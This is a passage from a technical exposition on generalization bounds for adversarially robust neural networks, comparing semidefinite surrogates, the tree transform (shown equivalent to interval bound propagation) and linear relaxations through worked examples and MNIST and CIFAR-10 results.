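The proof uses very little of the semidefinite program. It needs only a number L(f) such that no perturbation in the ball, around any input, can lower the margin by more than εL(f). This makes L(f) a global Lipschitz constant of the margin with respect to the ℓ∞ norm, and any such constant gives a surrogate and a bound of the same form. For instance, the penalty 2ε · max Σ|Aᵢⱼ|, with the maximum over the classes, could replace the program. It also never exceeds 2εb₁b₂, so the complexity terms of the theorem would be identical. The program helps only in T(f), where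 a smaller penalty lets more training examples pass. For the two-unit network |x₁ − x₂| of the previous section, the program's certificate is 2ε, while ε·Σ|Aᵢⱼ| is 4ε.

The theorem's penalty term, 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n), can be avoided. Subtracting the same fixed number from every margin of every network adds nothing to the complexity, because the random signs average to zero. We can therefore apply the ordinary margin bound at each of the thresholds γ, 2γ, 3γ, ..., up to the largest possible penalty. With N thresholds, requiring all N bounds to hold at once replaces log(2/δ) with log(2N/δ) in the confidence term. Each network then uses the first threshold at or above its own penalty, which is at most γ too high. This removes the penalty term, but the bound now counts training examples with margins up to 2γ + pen(f) instead of γ + pen(f). If the largest penalty is 1,000 times γ and n is 60,000, the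 theorem's penalty term is about 4, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. With the grid of thresholds and δ = 0.01, that term disappears and the confidence term rises from 0.020 to 0.030.

Requiring robustness therefore weakens a bound of this type almost entirely through the penalty T(f). A network with a large penalty needs large clean margins on its training data, and no refinement of the complexity argument changes that.

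### What "no explicit dimension dependence" means

Yin and colleagues emphasize that their bound does not depend explicitly on dimension when the first layer has bounded ℓ1 norm. Apart from logarithms, neither d nor m appears in the formula. But b₁ limits a sum over all m × d hidden weights, which usually grows with both d and m.

If the hidden weights are initialized randomly with variance 2/d, a common choice for ReLU networks, the average absolute weight is about 1.13/√d, so ‖W₁‖₁ is about 1.13·m√d. For 500 hidden units and 784 pixels this is roughly 15,800, while the spectral norm of the same matrix is only about 2.5. To keep b₁ fixed as images get larger, a network would have to rely on relatively few pixels or give each one less weight. Some problems allow this, but the theorem does not show that trained networks do it.

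The ℓ1 limit also makes C larger than necessary. The 2017 bound requires only the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of W₁, which is about 707 in this example, 22 times smaller than ‖W₁‖₁. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the two norms can differ by a factor of up to √d, and they replaced one with the other between their preprint and the final version of their paper. Yin and colleagues use b₁ for both norms because the penalty uses the ℓ1 norm anyway. Limiting the row lengths separately would tighten C with no downside.

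If the penalty is a different Lipschitz constant, the bound can depend on the dimension d again. If the cruder spectral-norm penalty of Raghunathan and colleagues replaces the semidefinite one, the theorem needs no ℓ1 limit for the penalty, but the penalty term becomes proportional to ε√d · s₁s₂/√n. The factor √d appears because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have Euclidean length ε√d.

### The √d lower bound

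For the exact robust loss, Yin and colleagues also proved a bound in the other direction, their Theorem 6. It concerns two-class ReLU networks with a single output, of any depth, whose spectral norms multiply to at most r. The complexity of their worst-case margins is at least

c · r · ( ‖X‖/n + ε√(d/n) )

for some universal constant c > 0. Without an adversary, the complexity of networks with limited norms depends on dimension only logarithmically, so the ℓ∞ attack is responsible for the √d.

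The proof shows that the class contains linear classifiers. A network with two hidden units, ρ(⟨w, x⟩) and ρ(−⟨w, x⟩), computes ⟨w, x⟩ exactly by subtracting the second from the first. Its weight matrices have spectral norms √2·‖w‖₂ and √2, whose product is 2‖w‖₂, so the class contains every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ up to r/2. The lower bound for linear classifiers therefore applies to the class.

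Theorem 6 does not conflict with Theorem 8, because the two theorems limit different norms. Consider a weight vector whose d entries all equal r/(2√d). Its Euclidean length is r/2, so it belongs to the class of Theorem 6. Its entries add up to r√d/2, and the first layer contains them twice, so the network satisfies the limits of Theorem 8 only if b₁ is at least r√d. With b₂ = √2, the penalty term 2εb₁b₂/√n is then at least 2√2·εr√(d/n), which grows with √d when ε, r and n are fixed. If b₁ stays fixed while d grows, the class in Theorem 8 excludes the spread-out weight vectors that make the lower bound large. The theorems also concern different losses, so an upper bound on the complexity of the surrogate wouldn't contradict a lower bound for the robust loss even if the classes were the same.

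The lower bound is also about margins before the ramp loss confines them to the range from 0 to 1. For a linear classifier the exact penalty, ε‖w‖₁, doesn't depend on the input either, so the grid of thresholds works there too and leaves the penalty's √d only inside a logarithm. A large complexity of the worst-case margins is thus compatible with a much smaller gap in robust error. (The Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues is no exception. Its inputs get longer as d grows, which raises the margins part of the bound.)

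*Bridging the Gap* later proved an upper bound for the exact loss that holds for networks of any depth, with limits on the spectral norm and the entrywise ℓ1 norm of every layer. It has the same form as the 2017 bound for clean data, but uses the length of the longest perturbed input instead of the longest clean one. An ℓ∞ attack adds at most ε√d to this length, or 2.8 for MNIST at ε = 0.1. So √d appears explicitly in a bound that limits ℓ1 norms, though its effect is modest at this attack size.

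### Does ℓ1 regularization help in practice?

Yin and colleagues suggested, based on their theory, that limiting the ℓ1 norms of the weights might improve robust generalization. They tested this on MNIST by adding λ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights to the adversarial training loss.

They began with linear classifiers, for which they could compute the worst perturbation exactly. They trained on only 1,000 images so that the gap between training and test error under attack would be easy to see, and repeated each setting ten times with fresh samples. The gap shrank as λ increased.

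A further experiment, with λ = 0, varied the dimension by shrinking the images from 784 pixels to 196 and enlarging them to 3,136, with the brightness rescaled so that each image kept its Euclidean length. The gap grew with the dimension, as the theory predicts. However, enlarging an image this way turns each pixel of value a into four pixels of value a/2, while ε stays the same. Four equal weights w then contribute 2wa to the score, and the adversary can shift that contribution by 4wε. A single pixel in the original image, with weight 2w and an attack of size 2ε, gives the same contribution and the same shift. The experiment therefore confirms that the product ε√d matters, but it can't separate the effect of a larger dimension from that of a stronger attack.

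In their last experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on the whole MNIST training set, using PGD adversarial training and the ℓ1 penalty. The gap between training and test error under PGD again fell as λ increased. This is evidence for the ℓ1 suggestion, but it does not test the theorem, which covers a single hidden layer and bounds the risk through a surrogate that they did not compute. They also plotted only the gap, which a large enough λ would close by driving every weight to zero, so the test error under attack matters more.

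Later work on robust error gives ℓ1 regularization mixed support. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) analysed a mathematically tractable high-dimensional model under ℓ∞ attacks and checked the results with simulations in 1,000 dimensions. When both penalties were tuned optimally, ℓ1 regularization gave lower robust error than ℓ2 for some combinations of ε and sample size. When data were scarce, it did better because fewer inputs were classified correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one.

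The result was less encouraging for a deep network on CIFAR-10. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a ResNet-18 against PGD with ε = 8/255 and tried a range of strengths for each penalty. The table gives the test error under PGD at the best strength.

| Method | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 regularization | 48.6% | 53.0% |
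| ℓ2 regularization | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |

With ℓ1 regularization, the network lost 4.4 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, half as much as with ℓ2 regularization, but its best checkpoint was worse. Rice and colleagues found that neither penalty could eliminate robust overfitting without restricting the network so much that it performed poorly. Early stopping, which ended training when the error on 1,000 held-out images was lowest, gave better results than either penalty did at the end of training, without explicitly limiting the weights.

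## How does the tree transform bound deeper networks?

The semidefinite surrogate covers one hidden layer of ReLU units. Khim and Loh wanted a surrogate for any number of layers and any activation function s that never decreases, has slope at most 1 and satisfies s(0) = 0. They replace f with a transformed function rather than subtracting a penalty from the margin. The transformed function's ordinary loss at the clean input is at least the robust loss of f. They then apply standard learning theory to the transformed function.

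### Moving the maximum into the function

Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with a single output f(x) whose sign is the prediction. For any loss that never increases as y·f(x) rises, such as the ramp loss, the hinge loss or the cross-entropy, the adversary only needs the smallest score in the ball if the label is +1, or the largest if it is −1. The sup transform Ψf is that extreme score:

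Ψf(x, +1) = min f(x′) and Ψf(x, −1) = max f(x′), over all x′ in the ball.

The robust loss of f is then exactly the ordinary loss of Ψf:

max ℓ(f(x′), y) = ℓ(Ψf(x, y), y).

For a linear classifier, Ψf is the closed form from the first section, ⟨w, x⟩ − yε‖w‖_q. For a network, computing Ψf is as hard as computing the robust loss, because it requires the same search. But Ψf is easier to analyze because it is the smallest or largest value of a score, without the loss applied, and a proof can use the score's layered structure.

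### One layer at a time

Suppose the label is +1, so that we need a lower bound on the smallest score. The score is a weighted sum over the last hidden layer,

f(x′) = Σ bⱼ s(uⱼ(x′)),

where uⱼ(x′) is the input to hidden unit j and may depend on x′ through any number of earlier layers. Lemma 8 of Khim and Loh, rewritten for a minimum, states that

min Σ bⱼ s(uⱼ(x′)) ≥ Σ bⱼ s(min uⱼ) + Σ bⱼ s(max uⱼ),

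where the first sum on the right runs over the units with positive bⱼ and the second over those with negative bⱼ. Each minimum and maximum on the right is over the whole ball, separately for each unit.

The proof has two steps. First, the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima, because an adversary who may choose a different x′ for each term can also choose the same one for all. Second, since s never decreases, each term bⱼ s(uⱼ) is smallest where uⱼ is smallest if bⱼ is positive, and where uⱼ is largest if bⱼ is negative. This step is an equality, so all the slack comes from letting the adversary choose a separate x′ for each unit.

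Each uⱼ is itself a weighted sum over the layer below, so the lemma applies again, with the roles of positive and negative weights swapped for a maximum. This repeats down to the first hidden layer, where the inputs ⟨aⱼ, x′⟩ are linear in x′ and their extremes are exactly ⟨aⱼ, x⟩ ± ε‖aⱼ‖_q.

To lower the score, the adversary lowers units that have positive weights and raises units that have negative ones. To raise a unit, it raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so two negative weights in a row bring it back to lowering a unit. Whether it raises or lowers a first-layer unit therefore depends on the sign of the product of the weights along the path from that unit to the output. Different paths can have different signs, so the same unit may have to be low on one path and high on another.

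The tree transform Tf puts this into one formula. Make a separate copy of each hidden unit for every path from it to the output, so that the network becomes a tree. Then change the input of each first-layer copy from ⟨aⱼ, x⟩ to

⟨aⱼ, x⟩ − y · sgn(path) · ε‖aⱼ‖_q,

where sgn(path) is the sign of the product of the weights from that copy up to the output, and evaluate the rest of the network as usual. Proposition 3 in the paper follows by applying Lemma 8 once per layer:

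max ℓ(f(x′), y) ≤ ℓ(Tf(x, y), y).

This makes the right-hand side a surrogate adversarial loss. For a network with one hidden layer, this loss reduces to the construction in the first section, where the adversary picked a separate t for each hidden unit.

### A network with two hidden layers

Take two inputs, two ReLU units in each hidden layer, and one output:

h₁ = ρ(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ρ(x₁ − x₂)

g₁ = ρ(2h₁ − h₂), g₂ = ρ(h₁ + h₂)

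f = 2g₁ − g₂

The example is x = (1, 0.5) with label +1, and the adversary can change each coordinate of x by up to ε = 0.2. The table shows every value in the network as the adversary gets more freedom.

| | No attack | One perturbation | One for each second-layer unit | One for each path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, passed to g₁ | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| h₂, passed to g₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
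| g₁ | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| h₁, passed to g₂ | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| h₂, passed to g₂ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| g₂ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| f | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

All four units stay active throughout this ball, so the network simplifies there to f = 6x₂. The real adversary's best attack lowers x₂ to 0.3, which reduces the score to 1.8.

Applying Lemma 8 once gives g₁ and g₂ separate perturbations. Within the ball, g₁ equals x₁ + 3x₂, which is smallest at (0.8, 0.3), and g₂ equals 2x₁, which is largest when x₁ = 1.2. No single input attains both extremes, so the bound drops to 2 × 1.7 − 2.4 = 1.0.

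Applying it again gives each of the four paths its own perturbation:

- From h₁ through g₁, the weights are 2 and 2. The sign is positive, so the input of h₁ falls by 0.4.
- From h₂ through g₁, the weights are −1 and 2. The sign is negative, so the input of h₂ rises by 0.4.
- From h₁ through g₂, the weights are 1 and −1, and the input of h₁ rises by 0.4.
- From h₂ through g₂, the weights are also 1 and −1, and the input of h₂ rises by 0.4.

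The bound on the score now uses h₁ = 1.1 and h₁ = 1.9 at the same time, and its value is −0.2. With the ramp loss and γ = 1, the robust loss of this example is 0 and the surrogate loss is 1, so the slack between them is as large as possible. If the attack size is halved to ε = 0.1, the three bounds are 2.4, 2.0 and 1.4, and the surrogate loss is 0.

The slack arises because the adversary in the tree can push the same input up on some paths and down on others. For example, the effects of x₁ on the score along the four paths are 4, −2, −1 and −1. In the network these cancel, so the score doesn't depend on x₁, but in the tree they add up in absolute value, to 8.

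### Why two numbers per neuron are enough

The number of paths is the product of the widths of the hidden layers. (The product printed in the paper omits the first hidden layer, so it would give two paths for the paper's two-by-two illustration, which correctly shows four.) A network with three hidden layers of 100 units each has a million paths, and the transform would need a perturbation for each one every time the weights change. Khim and Loh call this computation "prohibitive" for large networks and suggest reducing it by restricting the networks, for instance by fixing the signs of the weights in some layers.

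However, both copies of h₂ in the example have the value 0.9, because a copy's value depends on its path only through the path's sign. Each neuron therefore needs at most two values.

To prove it, give each neuron a lower limit and an upper limit. For a first-layer neuron these are s(⟨aⱼ, x⟩ − ε‖aⱼ‖_q) and s(⟨aⱼ, x⟩ + ε‖aⱼ‖_q). For a neuron in a later layer, with weights aᵣ on the neurons r below it, let

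lower = s( Σ aᵣ·lowerᵣ over positive aᵣ + Σ aᵣ·upperᵣ over negative aᵣ ),

upper = s( Σ aᵣ·upperᵣ over positive aᵣ + Σ aᵣ·lowerᵣ over negative aᵣ ).

The claim is that, for an example labelled +1, each copy of a neuron takes the neuron's lower limit if the copy's path sign is positive and the upper limit if it is negative.

In the first layer, this is the definition of the shift. Suppose it holds in one layer, and consider a copy with a positive path sign of a neuron in the next layer. If the weight aᵣ is positive, the copy of neuron r beneath it keeps the positive sign and contributes aᵣ·lowerᵣ. If aᵣ is negative, the sign reverses and the copy of neuron r contributes aᵣ·upperᵣ. The total is the formula for the lower limit. If the path sign is negative instead, every sign beneath it flips and the total is the formula for the upper limit. By induction, the claim holds in every layer.

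No weights remain to multiply at the output, so the sign is positive and Tf(x, +1) is a lower bound on the score. For the label −1, all the shifts reverse and Tf(x, −1) is an upper bound.

These formulas are interval bound propagation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed this method for training in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), which appeared in the same month as the tree transform. Their version tracks the centre μ and radius r of each interval. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The activation function then acts on both ends of the interval. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still uses the same absolute-value rule.

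In the example, the first-layer inputs have centres 1.5 and 0.5, both with radius 0.4. The second-layer inputs have centres 2.5 and 2.0 and radii 1.2 and 0.8. The output has centre 3 and radius 2 × 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.2, so it lies between −0.2 and 6.2. The lower bound matches the table.

Under the ℓ∞ attack, the tree transform and interval propagation are identical. For other ℓp balls, they agree if interval propagation starts from the exact first-layer limits. Starting from a box that encloses the ball would give a looser bound. Khim and Loh do not point out this equivalence, but it follows directly from their definition.

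The identity removes the objection that the tree transform takes too much computation. Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about two forward passes through the network, and the largest network they trained on CIFAR-10 had 230,000 hidden units. For a network with three layers of 100 units, it needs 600 numbers instead of the million perturbations. Khim and Loh came close to this result with an example network whose weights are all nonnegative except for one in the last layer. They evaluate a simplified transform by ordinary matrix multiplication, lowering the first-layer inputs for one half of the network and raising them for the other. The induction shows that the restriction on signs is unnecessary.

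It also means that results about either method apply to the other. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) analysed networks without activation functions in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. The true range of such a network's outputs has radius |W_L···W₁|ε. Interval propagation gives |W_L|···|W₁|ε, because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices instead of after. For two layers, they proved that the radii agree for every input box exactly when all paths with nonzero weight from any given input to any given output have the same sign. The example network behaves like a linear one within its ball, where its true radius is 6ε and interval propagation gives 16ε.

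In the other direction, the generalization bound that Khim and Loh proved for the tree transform also holds for interval bound propagation.

### The complexity of the transformed networks

The surrogate loss of f is the ordinary loss of Tf, so the uniform bound from the first section needs the Rademacher complexity of the class of transformed networks. Let the network have D hidden layers, and impose these limits:

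- In each layer above the first, the absolute weights into any one neuron add up to at most a fixed number. M is the product of these numbers over the D layers, including the output layer.
- The first-layer matrix has Frobenius norm at most α_F, and each of its rows satisfies ‖aⱼ‖_q ≤ α_q.
- Every training input has Euclidean length at most R.

Lemma 2 in the paper then states that

ℜ(TF) ≤ M · (α_F R + α_q ε) · (√(2D log 2) + 1) / √n.

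Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for ordinary networks of this kind. The adversary adds only the term α_q ε, and the number of paths does not appear in the bound.

The proof adapts an argument from *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, in which Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) remove one layer of a network at a time. To remove the top layer, start from

Σᵢ σᵢ Σⱼ bⱼ s(uⱼ(xᵢ)) ≤ (Σⱼ |bⱼ|) · maxⱼ |Σᵢ σᵢ s(uⱼ(xᵢ))|.

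The limit on the layer's weights bounds the first factor. Dropping the absolute value introduces a factor of 2, because the random signs are symmetric. The contraction inequality then removes s without increasing the bound, since s has slope at most 1 and s(0) = 0. The remaining expression has the same form one layer down. Repeating these steps D times in the obvious way produces a factor of 2^D, or 1,024 for ten hidden layers.

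Golowich and colleagues avoid the exponential growth with a simple trick. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

E[sup (...)] ≤ (1/λ) · log E[sup exp(λ · (...))],

and they remove the layers inside the exponential. The factors of 2 then multiply the expectation, and the logarithm turns their product into the sum (D log 2)/λ.

Once all the layers above the first are gone, only a single first-layer neuron remains, with its shift. Whichever neuron and path this is, the quantity in the exponent is at most λZ, where

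Z = M · ( α_F ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ + α_q ε |Σ σᵢyᵢ| ).

The size of the tree doesn't matter. Each step takes a maximum over more copies, but every path ends at a first-layer neuron shifted by ±ε‖aⱼ‖_q, and the same Z covers them all.

Write C for M(α_F R + α_q ε). The average of Z is at most C√n. Flipping one random sign changes Z by at most 2C, so by a standard concentration inequality its fluctuations contribute at most λC²n/2. Altogether,

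n · ℜ(TF) ≤ (D log 2)/λ + λC²n/2 + C√n,

and the best choice of λ gives the lemma. With ten hidden layers, the factor that depends on depth is 4.7 instead of 1,024.

The lemma's proof supports a tighter bound than the lemma states. The Frobenius norm is used only to bound the Euclidean length of one row of the first layer, so the largest row length can replace it. For a randomly initialized first layer with 500 units and 784 inputs, as in the previous section, the rows have length about 1.4 and the Frobenius norm is about 32. With this change, an ℓ∞ attack increases the bound by no more than lengthening every image by ε√d would. The bound that Xiao and colleagues proved for the exact loss has the same allowance.

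The limits on the other layers can still be restrictive, because they multiply. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 10 in each of four layers, M is 10,000.

### The risk bound

Combining the lemma with the uniform bound gives Corollary 2. Let ℓ be a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases with y·f(x) and has slope at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

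R̃(f) ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(Tf(xᵢ, yᵢ), yᵢ) + 2M(α_F R + α_q ε)(√(2D log 2) + 1)/√n + 3·√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

For the ramp loss, the middle term gains a factor of 1/γ. The training term is the empirical surrogate risk, which interval propagation computes exactly. The difference between f and Tf varies with the input, unlike the semidefinite penalty, so the surrogate isn't just the clean loss with a shifted threshold.

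Khim and Loh state the corollary with an extra step, R̃(f) = E[ℓ(Tf(x, y), y)], but Proposition 3 proves only that the left side is at most the right. The equality can fail badly. For the network above, if every example is the point (1, 0.5) with label +1 and ε is 0.2, the robust risk under the ramp loss is 0 and the expected loss of Tf is 1. The corollary still holds because its proof needs only the inequality, but a reader who took the equality literally would wrongly conclude that the theorem bounds the robust generalization gap. Xiao and colleagues correctly classify the theorem as a bound for a surrogate loss.

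The corollary has a second form, for the cross-entropy, which separates the clean loss from the effect of the attack. It replaces the training term with

(clean training loss) + ε · maxⱼ ‖aⱼ‖_q · M(f) · (average slope of the loss at Tf),

where M(f) is the product, over the layers above the first, of the largest absolute row sum in this particular network. The factor in front of the slope limits how far Tf can be from f. The slope is small for an example that the network still classifies confidently after the transformation, so such examples add little.

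This form resembles ordinary training with a regularizer, but it is looser. In the example network, the three layers have largest absolute row sums of 2, 3 and 3, so the factor is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, while the actual shift is 3.2. The clean cross-entropy is 0.07 and the cross-entropy of Tf is 1.15, but the second form gives 2.93. (These figures use base-2 logarithms, as the paper's definition of the loss does. Its formula for the slope uses natural logarithms, so the slope and complexity terms as printed need a factor of 1.44. The proof also caps the loss at 1, so the left side should be the capped cross-entropy, which is still never below the 0–1 error.)

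### More than two classes

With K classes, Khim and Loh transform each class's score separately. They use the lower limit on the correct class's score and the upper limits on the other classes' scores, then apply the ramp loss to the resulting margin. Gowal and colleagues use the same worst-case scores in their training loss.

Even the sup transform is no longer exact here, since each score now has its own perturbation. The network from the second section has a single hidden unit h = ρ(x₁ − x₂) and scores the correct class 3h and the wrong class 2h. At x = (1, 0) with ε = 0.1, h ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. The correct class's score can fall to 2.4 and the wrong one's can rise to 2.4, which leaves a margin of 0, although the true worst margin is 0.8. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the two rows of output weights before propagating the intervals through the last layer. The bound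 then applies to 3h − 2h = h, which gives 0.8. The same change works for the tree transform, by treating the difference between two scores as the output of a two-class network.

The risk bound keeps its form, but the factor in front of the complexity rises from 2/γ to 8K/γ. With K = 10 classes and γ = 1, it rises from 2 to 80. The increase comes from a general theorem about multiclass margins, not from the adversary. Khim and Loh suggest that a covering-number argument, like the one used to prove the semidefinite bound, might remove the linear dependence on K, though it would add terms that depend on depth.

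### Regression

In regression the label is a number and the loss is |f(x) − y|^r, capped at B^r. This loss is not monotone in f(x), because a prediction can be too high or too low. Khim and Loh write it as the larger of two monotone losses, one for overshooting the label and one for undershooting it. The worst overshoot in the ball occurs where f is largest and the worst undershoot where f is smallest, so the robust loss is again an exact function of the two extremes. Replacing these extremes with the two bounds from the tree transform gives the surrogate.

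Suppose the network above should output 2.5 at the point (1, 0.5), with ε = 0.2, squared error and a cap too high to matter. Its true outputs in the ball range from 1.8 to 4.2, so the robust loss is 1.7² = 2.89. The limits −0.2 and 6.2 give a surrogate loss of 3.7² = 13.69.

The complexity term of the risk bound has the factor 4rB^(r−1), compared with 2 in the two-class bound. The 2 becomes 4 because the bound uses two transformed functions instead of one, and rB^(r−1) is the steepest slope of the capped loss. The confidence term grows by a factor of B^r. The paper allows any r > 0, but the slope is bounded only when r is at least 1.

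## Which surrogate is tighter, and how much do they overestimate?

Both risk bounds contain the average surrogate loss on the training set, so any slack in the surrogate weakens the guarantee. Yin and colleagues thought the two surrogates were not directly comparable. Khim and Loh tried to prove in an appendix that neither is always smaller than the other. Their statement is true, but half of the proof contains an error, and the network they use can't be used to prove that half.

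### Two networks, two winners

Khim and Loh's network has three inputs, two hidden units and three classes:

h₁ = ρ(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃), h₂ = ρ(10x₁ + 20x₂ + 30x₃)

The scores are T, −aT and −bT, where T = h₁ + h₂ and 0 < a < b, and the first class is correct. If a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and x = (1, 1, 1), then T is 66 and the margin is 1.5 × 66 = 99. With ε = 0.1, the best attack lowers every input by 0.1, which reduces T by 10%, so the true worst margin is 89.1.

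The tree transform also gives 89.1. Lowering T reduces the correct score and raises both wrong ones, so the same perturbation is worst on every path, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing a separate perturbation for each.

The semidefinite surrogate subtracts ε/2 times the largest of the three program values, which Khim and Loh correctly compute as 264, 264a and 264b. The largest is 264, so the penalty is 0.05 × 264 = 13.2 and the bound on the margin is 85.8. But they then use 264b as the maximum, which is right only if b is at least 1. With b = 0.6 this gives 91.08, and they conclude that the semidefinite surrogate is tighter. A real attack reduces the margin to 89.1, so 91.08 can't be a valid lower bound. No other values of a and b would make the semidefinite surrogate tighter, because the tree transform is exact on this network for all of them. The other half of the proof, which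 shows that the tree transform is tighter when b is large, is correct.

A different network proves the missing half. Let

h₁ = ρ(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ρ(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ρ(x₃),

with scores f₁ = h₃ − h₁ − h₂ and f₂ = −f₁. At x = (0, 0, 1) with label 1, the margin is 2. Since h₁ + h₂ = |x₁ − x₂|, an adversary with ε = 0.1 can raise that sum to 0.2 and lower h₃ to 0.9, which leaves a margin of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The program value is 12 for either class, so the semidefinite penalty is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and the surrogate is exact. The tree transform raises h₁ and h₂ to 0.2 at the same time, although at most one of them can be positive at any input. Its bound is 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0.

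| Network | Clean margin | True worst margin | Tree transform | Semidefinite surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khim and Loh's | 99 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| With \|x₁ − x₂\| | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The misprinted matrix happens to give the same program values in both cases. The surrogates also differ in how large an attack they can rule out. The second network withstands any ε below 1/3. The semidefinite surrogate certifies it up to that limit, but the tree transform certifies it only up to 0.2.

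### Where the slack comes from

In Khim and Loh's network, all the semidefinite slack comes from using a single penalty for all classes. The pairwise certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues gives a penalty of 9.9 and the exact margin, 89.1. Recentring the output weights by subtracting 0.2 from each also removes most of the slack, lowering the single penalty to 10.56 and raising the bound to 88.44.

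With one hidden layer, the tree transform can give a tighter bound than the pairwise semidefinite certificate only if some unit is inactive over part of the range the adversary uses. As before, let Aᵢⱼ be the effect of one input on the margin through one hidden unit. The tree transform lowers the margin by at most ε·Σ|Aᵢⱼ|, and by exactly that much if every unit passes on the whole change in its input. The pairwise penalty never exceeds the same sum, and it is smaller when the effects of different units cancel.

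This happens with the inactive unit from the section on the semidefinite program. Suppose the margin is ρ(x₃) − ρ(x₁ − x₂), the input is (0, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1. The tree transform gives the true worst-case margin, 0.9, but the semidefinite certificate gives 0.7.

### How separate perturbations compound with depth

The slack in the tree transform can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Take a network in which every weight matrix is

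```
    | 1   1 |
    | 1  -1 |
```

with ReLU units in between, and use the second output of the last matrix as the score. Start from x = (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.05. All units stay active throughout this ball, and two of these matrices in a row simply double both inputs. With L matrices (L even), the score is therefore 2^(L/2)·x₂, and the adversary can reduce it by only 10%.

| Weight matrices | Clean score | True worst score | Tree transform |
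|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.2 | −4.8 |

In the tree, every layer doubles the width of the intervals, because each neuron adds the uncertainty of both neurons below it. In the real network, much of that uncertainty cancels one layer later, so the width doubles only every two layers. The tree transform overestimates the adversary's effect by a factor of 2 with two matrices, 4 with four, 8 with six and 16 with eight.

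### Linear relaxations

Other upper bounds avoid much of this slack by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. Suppose the input u of a ReLU unit lies between s and t, with s negative and t positive. A linear-programming relaxation replaces the equation z = ρ(u) with three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ t(u − s)/(t − s).

Together, these inequalities confine the point (u, z) to a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on that interval. If u cannot change sign, the unit is linear on the interval and needs no relaxation. The program then finds the worst margin over a single input and all the hidden values the inequalities allow.

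Linear bound propagation is a faster approximation of the same idea. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its linear bounds, until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. It chooses the perturbation only after finding this function, whereas interval propagation in effect chooses a new one at every neuron.

The linear program is exact on both of the small networks above. In the second, the upper limits on h₁ and h₂ are (u + 0.2)/2 and (−u + 0.2)/2, where u = x₁ − x₂. They add up to 0.2 for every u, so the program captures the cancellation that the tree transform misses. It is also exact on the deep example with up to six matrices. With eight, the bounds from interval propagation are too loose to show that one hidden unit always stays on, and a linear program that relies on them gives 6.0. Computing the limits on the hidden units by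 the linear method too gives the true value of 7.2.

Linear relaxations still have slack when several units switch on or off together. The pair ρ(x₁ + x₂) + ρ(x₁ − x₂) from the section on the semidefinite program illustrates this. Starting from x = 0, these are the largest increases that each method allows:

| Method | Largest increase |
|---|---|
| True value | 2ε |
| Semidefinite relaxations | 2.41ε |
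| Linear relaxation | 3ε |
| Tree transform | 4ε |

Each unit already has the tightest possible convex bounds, so no convex relaxation that treats the two units separately can do better than 3ε. This is one case of a general limit. According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that the usual bound-propagation relaxation is already essentially optimal for each neuron under ℓ∞ attacks. Substantial improvements have to come from constraints that link neurons, or from splitting the problem into cases.

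### A semidefinite relaxation for any depth

The second program that Raghunathan and colleagues published in 2018 treats neurons jointly and works at any depth. It models each ReLU directly instead of bounding the gradient. The conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ u and z(z − u) = 0 describe the ReLU exactly, since the last one forces z to be either 0 or u. The program then collects all products of inputs and hidden values into one matrix and drops the rank condition, as the earlier program does. For a single ReLU this is looser than the triangle, but with several units the shared matrix rules out combinations that the linear program allows. The program also uses the interval around the given input, so it can ignore activation patterns that occur only elsewhere.

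The semidefinite program's advantage over linear programming can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the sum of the units in a layer with m units, d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, starting from x = 0 with ε = 1. The linear program's bound is always at least md/2, while the semidefinite program's is, with high probability, at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). For 100 inputs and 100 units, the tree transform gives 10,000, the linear program at least 5,000, and the semidefinite program at most about 2,000.

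They also tested three MNIST networks on 1,000 random test images with ε = 0.1. Two come from the papers that introduced the two early certificates. These networks have one layer of 500 hidden units and were trained to minimize those certificates. The third has three hidden layers and was trained adversarially. The table shows the share of images on which an attack succeeded or a certificate failed.

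| Network trained with | PGD attack | New semidefinite program | Linear program | Earlier semidefinite certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier semidefinite certificate | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Linear-programming certificate | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | n/a |

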